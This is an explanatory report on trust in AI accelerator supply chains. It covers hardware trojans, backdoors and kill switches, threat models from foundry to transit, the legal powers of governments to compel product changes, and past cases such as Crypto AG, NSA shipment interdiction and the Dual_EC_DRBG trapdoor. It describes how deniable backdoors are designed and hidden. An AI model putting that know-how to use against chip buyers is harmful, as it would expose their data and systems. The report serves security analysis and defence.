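# Trust in Chip Foundries and Third-Party Circuit Designs for AI Hardware under Government Pressure and Export Controls

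## Who could alter an AI chip before it reaches its buyer?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic on which AI models run. The best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of Nvidia, an American company that designs chips but owns no chip factories. Like nearly every advanced chip, an Nvidia GPU passes through many companies in several countries before it reaches a customer, and most of those companies have some opportunity to alter it. Hardware security is the study of how someone could make such changes, how others could detect them, and what a buyer can do when nobody can detect them. The subject became political once AI chips became strategic goods. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the fastest ones to China, and officials in both countries have voiced suspicions about what the other's equipment might contain.

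The H200, a Nvidia GPU that went on sale in 2024, is a useful chip to follow, because its route to Chinese buyers involves almost every kind of company in the industry and two governments as well. (The H20, a slower relative that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, comes out of much the same chain.)

### From specification to server rack

Work on a chip begins with a specification of what the chip should do and how fast. Engineers turn it into RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what a circuit does before it becomes gates and wires. Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, employs about 42,000 people in 38 countries, 31,000 of them in research and development, according to its *2026 Annual Review* (2026). Anyone with permission to edit the RTL could add a function to it. According to *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a rogue designer or team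 could do so at any level of description, from the whole system down to the logic gates. Management could also order the change, in which case the function would be in the specification from the start and pass every internal review.

Designers of large chips license ready-made circuit blocks, called third-party IP (intellectual property), for common jobs such as controlling memory. Nvidia says it licenses technology from other companies. The blocks come in three forms. Soft IP is RTL (register-transfer level) code, firm IP is a netlist (a list of gates and the connections between them), and hard IP is a finished piece of layout. Suppliers work in many countries, and any of them could deliver a block that does more than its documentation describes. Soft IP gives a malicious supplier the most freedom, but it is also the easiest form for the buyer to read.

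Design software then converts the RTL into a netlist and the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German group Siemens sell most of this software. A corrupted tool could in principle insert gates that no engineer wrote. Outside contractors could also alter the design. Some chip companies hire specialists to add the circuits that make later testing possible, and *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) treats them as untrusted in its threat model because they see the whole design.

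The layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. For the H200 this is TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC uses the layout file to prepare a set of masks, patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer, and then builds about 80 billion transistors for each GPU. According to *EVHA* (2022), an overview of computer vision for chip inspection, foundries have drawn more suspicion than other links in the supply chain because they need the complete design file to do this work. Someone at the foundry could add, delete or swap circuit cells while preparing the masks.

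Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory for its GPUs from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and from the American firm Micron. Any of them could alter its own chips, which Nvidia did not design. TSMC then mounts stacks of this memory beside the GPU on a shared slab of silicon, in a packaging process called CoWoS. A packaging firm could substitute a part or add one at this stage.

Testing follows each of the main manufacturing steps. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, calls testing a security-critical stage because a dishonest tester could release chips that nobody has properly examined. Nvidia uses subcontractors and contract manufacturers to assemble, test and package its final products. They include Hon Hai and Wistron of Taiwan, and Fabrinet, whose main factories are in Thailand.

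Nvidia also writes the firmware, the low-level software that starts the GPU and controls it, and signs each version cryptographically. A small part of the chip, the root of trust, holds keys and blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature. Whoever controls the signing key can therefore change how the chip behaves after its sale, without altering the hardware. Someone who copied the chip's internal keys at the factory could also later pass off another device as the genuine one.

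An assembler then builds the GPUs, often eight at a time, into a server with processors, network cards and management controllers, each with its own firmware. The assembler could add a component to a circuit board or load altered firmware. Most of Nvidia's supply chain is in Asia, but the company has begun production in the United States, with TSMC making chips in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL doing the advanced packaging, and Foxconn (Hon Hai's trade name) and Wistron assembling supercomputers in Texas. The move changes where each step happens much more than which companies carry it out.

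Before an H200 shipment bound for China leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must review it under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. The laboratory may test a sample that it picks from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States, do its testing there, and not be controlled by companies from China or certain other countries. The rule names only performance figures for checking, such as total processing performance and memory bandwidth, which must not exceed what the exporter declared. The bureau's press release described the purpose more broadly, as verifying "performance and security", but the rule prescribes no test for hidden functions. The review therefore adds another point in the United States where people handle the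 chips before they reach a Chinese buyer, and the laboratory's certificate goes to the US government.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were by then in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, and that small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. A buyer who gets chips this way may not know who had them before.

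### Trojans, backdoors, kill switches and mistakes

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. It usually has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, what it does once activated. An attacker chooses a very rare trigger so that ordinary testing does not activate the trojan.

A backdoor is a hidden way around a product's normal security, whoever put it there. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* defines the term more strictly, as an intentional construct that gives access to otherwise privileged functions or information. Under this definition, a backdoor always has four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and the privileged state the payload leads to. A hardware trojan may open a backdoor or only break the chip, and a backdoor may exist entirely in firmware, with no change to any circuit.

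A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. It is a disclosed function if the buyer knows about it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that some chip firms already offer "operating licenses" that let them deactivate certain features remotely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip to stop it from working without a valid licence. One threat to this scheme is an attacker who tampers with the design or manufacturing to misuse the blocks, so a buyer could know about the switch and still be wrong about who can operate it.

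A deliberate flaw can be identical to an ordinary vulnerability, which is a mistake that an attacker can exploit. Thomas and Francillon illustrate this with a buffer overflow, in which a program copies a user's input into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. An overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who crafts it well can take control of the program. The flaw is a backdoor if the programmer left out the check on purpose and a vulnerability if the programmer forgot it, but the finished program is the same in both cases.

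The circuit that keeps one customer's data apart from another's might fail for a single unusual combination of requests. An engineer may have missed that combination by mistake or ignored it at someone's request, and the gates would be the same in both cases. *Design for Assurance* (2023), a study of how to check licensed circuit blocks, acknowledges that there is no strict line between a hardware trojan and a design flaw that tests rarely reach.

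Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. For software, Thomas and Francillon suggest checking version records, which can show who introduced a change and when, as happened with a failed attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003. An analyst without such records can compare successive versions of a product and ask whether a change had any legitimate purpose. Thomas and Francillon acknowledge that these methods rest on human judgement and do not prove intent. They sort suspicious constructs into intentional backdoors, accidental vulnerabilities and, between them, deniable backdoors, which look like bugs but which someone could argue on other grounds are deliberate. None of the eleven real backdoors they analysed, from products such as routers and cameras, was deniable, since each had an explicit trigger such as a hard-coded password. This is poor evidence that deniable backdoors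 are rare, because a researcher who came across one would probably report it as a bug.

### Four threat models

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who the attacker is, what the attacker can access and who is honest. The threat models relevant to AI chips differ mainly in who holds a reference design, which engineers often call a golden model. This is a version of the chip or its layout, known to be clean, that someone can compare with a suspect chip.

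Researchers have studied the dishonest foundry most, because factories cost so much that most chip companies have to let someone else manufacture their chips. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) assumes that every step except fabrication is honest and that a trusted party tests the finished chips. *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) explains that natural variation between chips helps to hide a foundry's changes to the design. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) applies the model to AI hardware. Vendor A designs an accelerator and tests it before sale, but vendor B, a foundry or an IP supplier, has altered the circuit so that its arithmetic units wear out early and produce errors. Nvidia's arrangements fit these assumptions only loosely, because it hires outside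 firms for testing as well as manufacturing.

A chip designer can check for tampering by a dishonest foundry because it still has the layout it sent. It can open a finished chip, photograph the layers and compare them with that layout. An added trojan takes up space in the silicon, so the comparison can reveal it. Checking 80 billion transistors this way is very difficult, but the designer knows what each layer should look like.

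The designer loses most of that advantage when the IP supplier is dishonest. The designer knows in general terms what a licensed block is supposed to do, but often knows little about how the block does it. In the threat model of *Design for Assurance*, the supplier hides undocumented functions in the RTL or the netlist and tests them at length to make sure that they stay inactive except under rare conditions. If a clean version of the block exists, the supplier has it. The designer's own layout includes the trojan, so a finished chip could match that layout perfectly and still contain the hidden function. The designer is left with analysing the block itself against its written specification.

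A dishonest designer is harder to catch than a dishonest manufacturer. Rekhi and colleagues rate the threats from 0 to 10, where 10 is a conspiracy of all the parties who could insert a trojan. Taking the manufacturer out of the conspiracy lowers the score to 8, and taking the designer out lowers it to 6. The scores only rank the threats by severity, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a trigger that almost never occurs by chance, whereas a manufacturer has to add extra hardware to somebody else's layout, where it is easier to spot.

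How a malicious change can be detected depends on whether an employee or the company is responsible. If one engineer acts alone, the company is also a victim and can search earlier versions of its RTL for the change. If the company takes part, willingly or under government order, its official design contains the added function, so comparing the chip with that design will not reveal it.

The customer has only a data sheet, some software and the chips. With enough money and skill, it can grind a chip down and recover the circuits, but it has no original design to compare them with. Comparing one chip with another may not help either, because a compromise at the design, packaging or foundry stage can affect an entire production run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the more serious danger from hostile states. A Chinese cloud company with Nvidia GPUs is in this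 position, as is a company outside China that buys accelerators from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

Interdiction, the interception of goods in transit, gives an attacker fewer options. Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert a trojan circuit into a chip after it is packaged. The attacker can still tamper with the circuit board, replace the firmware or swap the chip for another. Only the intercepted crates are affected, so a careful buyer can compare a suspect server with one that came by a different route. The designer also shares the buyer's interest in detecting this tampering. It can provide board drawings and firmware signatures, and it can support attestation, in which the chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the firmware it runs. This help is useful only if the buyer trusts the designer.

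Several of these parties may also act together, which Rekhi and colleagues consider the more serious danger. A state with power over both a chip designer and the laboratory that tests its exports could compromise both at once. The table does not cover such combinations.

| Threat model | Who can check | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry deceives the designer | The designer | Its own layout |
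| The IP supplier deceives the designer | The designer, in part | The block's written specification; the supplier holds any clean copy |
| The designer deceives the customer | The customer, barely | The data sheet; the designer holds the only full design |
| A third party alters the goods in transit | The designer, or the customer with the designer's help | The designer's layout, board drawings and firmware signatures; servers that came by another route |

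## How could a government make a chip company change its product?

A government can get a hidden function into a company's chips in roughly six ways. It can order the company to add the function and forbid it to talk about the order. It can pressure the company through its power over export licences, or through its position as a shareholder or large customer. It can find willing partners in the company's management, recruit a single employee, or alter the product without anyone at the company knowing. These methods vary widely in how many people must keep the secret, and any of those people might talk, resign or leave a trace in the company's files.

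A 2016 court case gives a rough idea of how few people such a change can involve. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the iPhone's operating system without the protections against password guessing, so that it could open a phone used by a dead gunman. Apple told the court that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. An iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed, much as a GPU runs only firmware that its designer has signed, so a hidden change to GPU firmware might need a similar number of people, plus whoever controls the signing key.

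A change to the circuits involves more people, because other engineers verify the RTL, lay out the chip and write its tests. Dozens might work with the added gates, but few would need to know their purpose. A manager could describe the function as a diagnostic feature, and the engineers would treat it like any other.

### American surveillance directives

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. According to the statute's text on congress.wiki, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could direct a company in writing to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, in a way that protected its secrecy. The government paid the company at the prevailing rate, and nobody could sue the company for helping.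 A company that objected could petition the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally sits in secret and could punish disobedience as contempt.

The statute does not mention changes to a product, but "assistance" is a broad word. In 2017 the intelligence director's office answered questions from Senator Ron Wyden. Techdirt's *Intelligence Director Says Gov't Can Demand Encryption Backdoors* took the answers to mean that officials could secretly ask a company to build a backdoor into a product as technical assistance, without the court's prior approval. The office also said that the government had not so far asked a provider to alter the encryption in its service or product. emptywheel's *Circumventing encryption is different than weakening or altering it* (2017) objected that Wyden had asked a wider question, about orders to "circumvent or weaken" encryption, and that a provider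 might have agreed without an order. In March 2026 Wyden and three other senators introduced the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which has a section on court supervision of demands for technical assistance.

Section 702 would still be an awkward way to make a company change a chip, because any assistance has to serve the collection of foreign intelligence. A circuit that leaked a customer's data might meet that requirement, but a kill switch doesn't collect intelligence.

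The company must also be an "electronic communication service provider". The definition in govinfo's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* covers telephone, email and cloud companies. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications. The Brennan Center's *RISAA's Surveillance Expansion* argues that this addition reaches a vast range of ordinary US businesses. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to apply the addition only to the kind of provider whose court case had prompted it. A company that only sold chips would have no access to them afterwards, so it would probably fall outside even the broad reading. Nvidia also sells cloud computing and software for managing GPUs, which makes its position less clear.

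Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but directives already in force stay enforceable until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance can continue until March 2027, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, published while a few leading Democrats were pressing for a renewal.

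Yahoo's case shows how a company might handle a secret demand for new engineering work. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had built software to search all its users' incoming email on behalf of US intelligence. According to Fortune's *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016), the demand came in a 2015 order from a secret court, and critics thought the order relied on a new interpretation of what technical assistance a court could require. Yahoo called the Reuters report misleading.

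According to an account published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, only the chief executive, the general counsel and the email engineers who wrote the program knew about it. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the chief security officer did not know. His team discovered the software in May 2015, within months of its creation, and he resigned in June. Former employees later told Reuters. Telling so few people kept the program hidden from the public for about a year and a half, but not from the security team, whose job was to look for intruders.

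### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president power over private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, an AI company that would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The dispute raised a legal question that a chip company would also face, which is whether the Act lets the government force a company to change its product.

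*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two powers in Title I of the Act. One lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders for the same product, which is routine. The other lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

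The main question is whether the president can demand a product the company does not make. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have held that he can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, takes the narrower view that the president would need clear authorization from Congress. A Commerce Department regulation partly supports Baker. It normally lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, but the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks that forcing Anthropic to retrain its model would look much more like demanding a new product than forcing it to drop a clause from its contract would.

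An H200 with a secret circuit is also a new product, so the narrow reading would protect Nvidia. On the broad reading, the government could call the engineering work a service, because the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. It could also call the hidden function a condition on how Nvidia distributes its chips. No court has settled which reading is correct. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

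The Act is also poorly suited to secrecy. Congress designed it for procurement, and a company that wanted to resist would probably comply under protest and go straight to court. A classified contract could keep the details from the public, but lawyers, contracting officers and perhaps a judge would know about it, as well as the engineers.

### British notices

The British law comes closer than either American one to letting the government control how a product works. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications or postal operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to stay able to help with authorised surveillance. The notice can cover the operator's equipment, the security of its services, and the removal of encryption it has applied. The minister must consider cost and technical feasibility, and a judicial commissioner must approve the notice.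 The notice can bind companies outside the United Kingdom, and the recipient needs permission to reveal it.

The Act also provides for national security notices. The campaign group Privacy International (2023) points out that these can require an operator to help an intelligence service with its activities under other laws, some of which have been used to authorise interference with equipment. The Act's *Miscellaneous and general provisions* make any conduct that such a notice requires lawful for all purposes. On a narrower reading, a notice can only compel help with something an agency already has authority to do, because it cannot replace a warrant that another law requires.

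Both kinds of notice apply to operators, and a company that only designs chips is not clearly one. Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are used in many AI servers, licenses circuit blocks and does not carry anyone's messages. A notice to a cloud company, however, could affect the firmware and software it runs on its own GPUs.

Apple's experience suggests that a government order is hard to hide when the company would rather remove a feature than weaken it. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that Britain had demanded access to encrypted cloud backups, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users. A chip designer could likewise withdraw from the market of the government that issued the order, but it could not easily leave its home country.

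### Chinese intelligence and vulnerability law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law does not mention changes to products, but it also does not limit assistance to handing over data.

Huawei's lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun told the US Federal Communications Commission in 2018 that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to make an equipment manufacturer install a backdoor. They could point to Article 8 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires intelligence work to respect the lawful interests of organisations. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the written limits matter less than whether a company could enforce them against the Party and the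 state, and he doubted that it could.

The word "assist" in the Chinese law is no more explicit about product changes than "assistance" in Section 702. But the American law restricted which companies officials could direct and for what purpose, and it let those companies challenge directives in a secret court. The Chinese law covers every organisation and provides no independent judge. This gives American buyers more reason to suspect Huawei than Chinese buyers have to suspect Nvidia, though the difference is smaller than it might seem, because that court protects foreign customers only if the company chooses to challenge a directive.

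China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities require a company that supplies network products, including hardware, in China to report a security flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists, except in special circumstances, and may not share them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. When an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a serious flaw in the widely used Log4j software in 2021, the company told the software's developers before telling the ministry, and the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months.

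These rules only require companies to share information, so the product doesn't change. But a government that learns of a flaw before it is fixed could exploit it in the meantime, which in practice would give it a temporary backdoor. No one at the company would have to be involved except the security staff who filed an ordinary report. US agencies also find flaws and keep some secret for their own use, but US law does not generally require companies to report unpatched flaws to the government.

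### Pressure without an order

Officials may not need a legal power if a company depends on their goodwill. Nvidia cannot sell its faster chips to China without a US licence, and the government can attach conditions to licences or delay them. Baker, writing about the Defense Production Act, observed that a power can give the government enough leverage even when it isn't used.

Nvidia's recent treatment of location tracking is consistent with this. Nvidia and others in an industry group had said that tracking chips was untested and might be infeasible. In late 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a tracking or inventory mechanism for exported AI chips. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Nvidia then announced it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software outside the United States.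 The software can report the location of processors for US government audits. Nvidia made this change publicly, but a government could use the same pressure to back a private request.

A covert request through the licensing system would involve more officials than a surveillance order, because the Commerce Department shares licence decisions with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. An official could avoid this by privately telling a chief executive that the licence depends on the request, which might leave no document linking the two. The company would still need its engineers to make the change. Beijing has similar leverage, since it decides whether Chinese companies may import Nvidia's chips and could ask for changes in return.

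Governments also own shares in chip companies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, which both designs processors and runs factories, for $8.9 billion. It paid with money it had already awarded Intel, including $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so its stake gives it no right to order an engineering change. Intel still warned investors that the stake could hurt its sales abroad, which made up about three-quarters of its revenue.

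State ownership is more extensive in China. State-backed investors are the largest shareholders in SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes chips for Huawei, and Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations. This gives officials a regular channel to management, but it is not evidence that any chip has been altered. In either country, share ownership mostly makes it easier for officials to make a private request and harder for the company to refuse. It does not reduce the number of engineers who would have to know about a change.

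A government that buys many chips can openly specify a special version for itself, and the company might later reuse parts of that version in its ordinary products. It can also use procurement to punish a supplier. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration had apparently dropped its Defense Production Act threat against Anthropic and turned to designating the company a supply-chain risk, which endangers its military business.

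### Partners, insiders and intruders

Some executives would cooperate out of patriotism, for money or in return for favours. The best-known example is Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker that American and West German intelligence secretly owned. A covert partnership needs only a few executives, designers and intelligence officers. It leaves no order for a court or a later government to release, and the company can control who works on the product. It could last for decades, but it relies on senior people lying to their staff.

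If a government recruits an insider, only one person at the company has to be involved. The insider needs permission to edit the RTL, layout or firmware, and must make a change that colleagues would approve. Large chip projects keep version records and require review, so the safest change for the insider would be one that looks like a mistake. However, a colleague might fix the supposed bug in the next version, and a function that needs a new signature would also require access to the signing key.

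A government can also change the product without the company's knowledge. Its hackers could steal a signing key, corrupt a circuit block at a supplier, or break into the network where engineers build firmware, much as Russian intelligence broke into the software company SolarWinds before 2020. The company could then sincerely deny any involvement. But discovery is more likely than if the company cooperated, because its security staff would be free to search for the intruders and motivated to find them.

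If a chip company's chief executive honestly tells buyers that the company has never built a backdoor, that is strong evidence that it hasn't built one under government order. It is weak evidence that no insider or intruder has added one, because the executive can speak only about what the company knows.

### Nexperia: a company that could not vouch for its own parts

A government can damage trust in a chip even if the chip has no hidden function. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors and ships more than 110 billion products a year. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States put on its export blacklist, the Entity List, in December 2024. In September 2025, Washington extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

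That month the Dutch government issued an order requiring official approval for the company's strategic decisions, such as moving parts of the business or dismissing executives. On October 7 an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. Jacobs reports in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* that China had suspended exports of the company's finished chips on October 4. Car manufacturers soon faced shortages.

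The Chinese units then stopped following instructions from headquarters. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), published on November 5, the Dutch management said it could not guarantee the intellectual property, technology, authenticity or quality of products delivered from its Chinese plant as of October 13. It had also stopped sending silicon wafers directly to the plant, which it said was refusing to pay. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global (2026) that about 70% of the company's shipments had come from that plant before the dispute.

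Headquarters did not allege tampering in its warning, and it had a commercial motive to steer customers away from a unit it no longer controlled. The Chinese side accused the Dutch managers of deleting email accounts and trying to build a supply chain without China. Whoever was right, a customer with two Nexperia transistors could no longer assume that the same management was responsible for both.

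China relaxed its export ban in early November 2025 and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the company remained split. By March 2026 the Chinese unit had announced that it was producing chips independently on 12-inch wafers, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026). Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan under the country's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

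In November 2026, Nexperia asked for $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants over an alleged rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejected the claims and accused the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

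AI accelerators are much more complex than diodes, and their makers are spread across more countries. If a government took control of a packaging plant or a regional subsidiary, the designer could just as quickly become unable to check what happened there. The Nexperia measures were public, so customers at least knew which parts to question.

### Who gains and who pays

A state that gets a hidden function into exported chips gains intelligence or the ability to disrupt a rival, while the company gains little and loses customers if anyone finds out. Under Section 702, for example, the government compensated a company for its assistance and protected it from lawsuits, but did not compensate it for the foreign customers it lost.

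Nvidia had $2.4 billion of sales in China in the quarter to October 2026, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate. If a hidden function in its chips carried a 10% chance of being exposed and ending those sales for a year, the expected loss would be about $1 billion. An agency that wanted Nvidia to cooperate willingly would have to offer something worth at least that much, or threaten something worse.

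The government can threaten Nvidia's Chinese sales because it also controls the export licence. If refusing carried more than a 10% chance of losing a year of those sales, cooperating would have a lower expected cost on these figures. Exposure would probably frighten buyers elsewhere too, which raises the threshold. If exposure cost three times as much as losing the Chinese sales, Nvidia would do better to refuse unless the chance of punishment exceeded 30%.

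The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. The calculation uses revenue instead of profit, which overstates the loss, and covers only one year, which understates it if customers never return. It also leaves out fines, the share price and the executives' reputations. The Chinese sales may be the weakest part of the example, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no further revenue from China. Exposure would now cost it little there, and the main commercial deterrent is the business it would lose in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia.

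A single discovered backdoor could damage national policy as well as the company, because the United States wants other countries to build their AI systems on American chips and China wants customers for Huawei's. That risk might matter a lot to a finance or trade ministry but not to an intelligence agency that needs access to one particular data centre. If the agency worked through an insider or an intrusion, it would not have to ask the ministry or the company.

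## Have governments hidden functions in exported equipment before?

Several governments have sold or delivered sabotaged equipment to foreign buyers, and in a few cases files from the agencies involved have become public. Other accounts rely on anonymous sources or on guesses about a function's purpose. No public case involves an altered AI chip, though one involves crates used to ship AI chips.

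### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries while the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a 2020 Washington Post investigation, draws on both agencies' internal histories. Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with American officials in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic model, the H-460, whose workings came entirely from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The CIA and the BND bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies.

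The machines relied on long streams of characters that looked random. The NSA's circuits repeated the stream often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern, so no secret password was needed. This could cut the time to break a message from months to seconds. Friendly governments got secure versions of the same products.

Since the weakness had no trigger, it would not meet Thomas and Francillon's strict definition of a backdoor, but it was designed to be deniable. The agencies required rigged algorithms to pass the usual statistical tests and to be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". In 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War. The company's scientific adviser, who worked for the agencies, flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

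This is the threat model in which the designer deceives the customer. Customers could open and test their machines but had no clean design to compare them with. The company's own engineers came much closer to discovering the rigging. Peter Frutiger fixed the weaknesses while visiting Syria. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and the chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a very strong algorithm that went into 50 machines before executives noticed. They sold those machines to banks and put the rigged algorithm back into the rest.

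The secret began to leak in 1992, when Iran arrested a salesman who knew nothing about the rigging. He talked to the Swiss press after his release, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun described the NSA's part. At least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost at once. The BND sold its half of the company to the CIA for $17 million, and Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994.

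American and German officials have not disputed that the internal histories are genuine, although the people who ran the operation had an interest in presenting it as a triumph. How the operation ended is less clear, because the histories do not cover that period and the claim that the CIA sold the company's assets in 2018 comes from current and former officials. Switzerland's role is also awkward because the country's neutrality helped sell the machines. A Swiss parliamentary committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, found in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that the country's foreign intelligence service had known about the foreign owners and the weak machines since autumn 1993. The service later worked with the Americans to collect intelligence abroad, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*.

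### Interception in transit

The NSA also altered equipment that other companies had made honestly. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article by an NSA manager in an internal newsletter, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed "beacon" implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on. Months later, one beacon made contact from equipment that the Syrian state telephone company had ordered for its internet backbone. The mobile network turned out to use the same backbone, so the agency could collect records of who called whom and from where.

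Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014. One photograph showed NSA employees opening a box from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping some equipment to false addresses, as the security writer Schneier (2015) recounted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*. False addresses make it harder for an agency to know which box to open, though they do not make a router harder to alter.

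This case fits the transit model exactly, and the main uncertainty is its scale. Cisco pointed out in its *Customer Recommendations* that the published material identified no specific product or implant technique, which left the company with nothing to repair. Manufacturers outside the United States were also affected. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* describes a 2013 slide about an order that the NSA intercepted on its way from a manufacturer in China to a network for classified telephone calls.

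The same leaked files describe a French case, but the evidence for it is weaker. According to an American intelligence wiki, France's foreign intelligence service delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. The wiki's source had only indirect access to this information.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper firewalls

Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict a device's random numbers can work out its keys. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator that the NSA wrote and NIST published as a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. The device holds a secret number s. In each round it adds together s copies of Q to get the point sQ, and outputs most of that point's x-coordinate. It then computes sP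 the same way, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number.

Nobody can feasibly work out s from sQ. But suppose that whoever chose the points picked them so that P = dQ, and kept the number d. The output omits only 16 bits of the coordinate, so this person can try the 65,536 possibilities, recover sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the device's next secret number, and every later output follows from it.

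Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 the New York Times reported, from Snowden's files, that the NSA had pushed the standard through. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never admitted to holding d, and outsiders cannot settle the matter by calculation, because working out d from P and Q is as infeasible as working out s. The case for a deliberate backdoor rests on the leaked files, the agency's authorship and the lack of any good reason to choose such a slow generator.

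The closest threat model is a dishonest IP supplier, except that the weakness was in a standard instead of a circuit block. A company that implemented the generator perfectly would have passed every check against the specification, because the specification itself contained the weakness.

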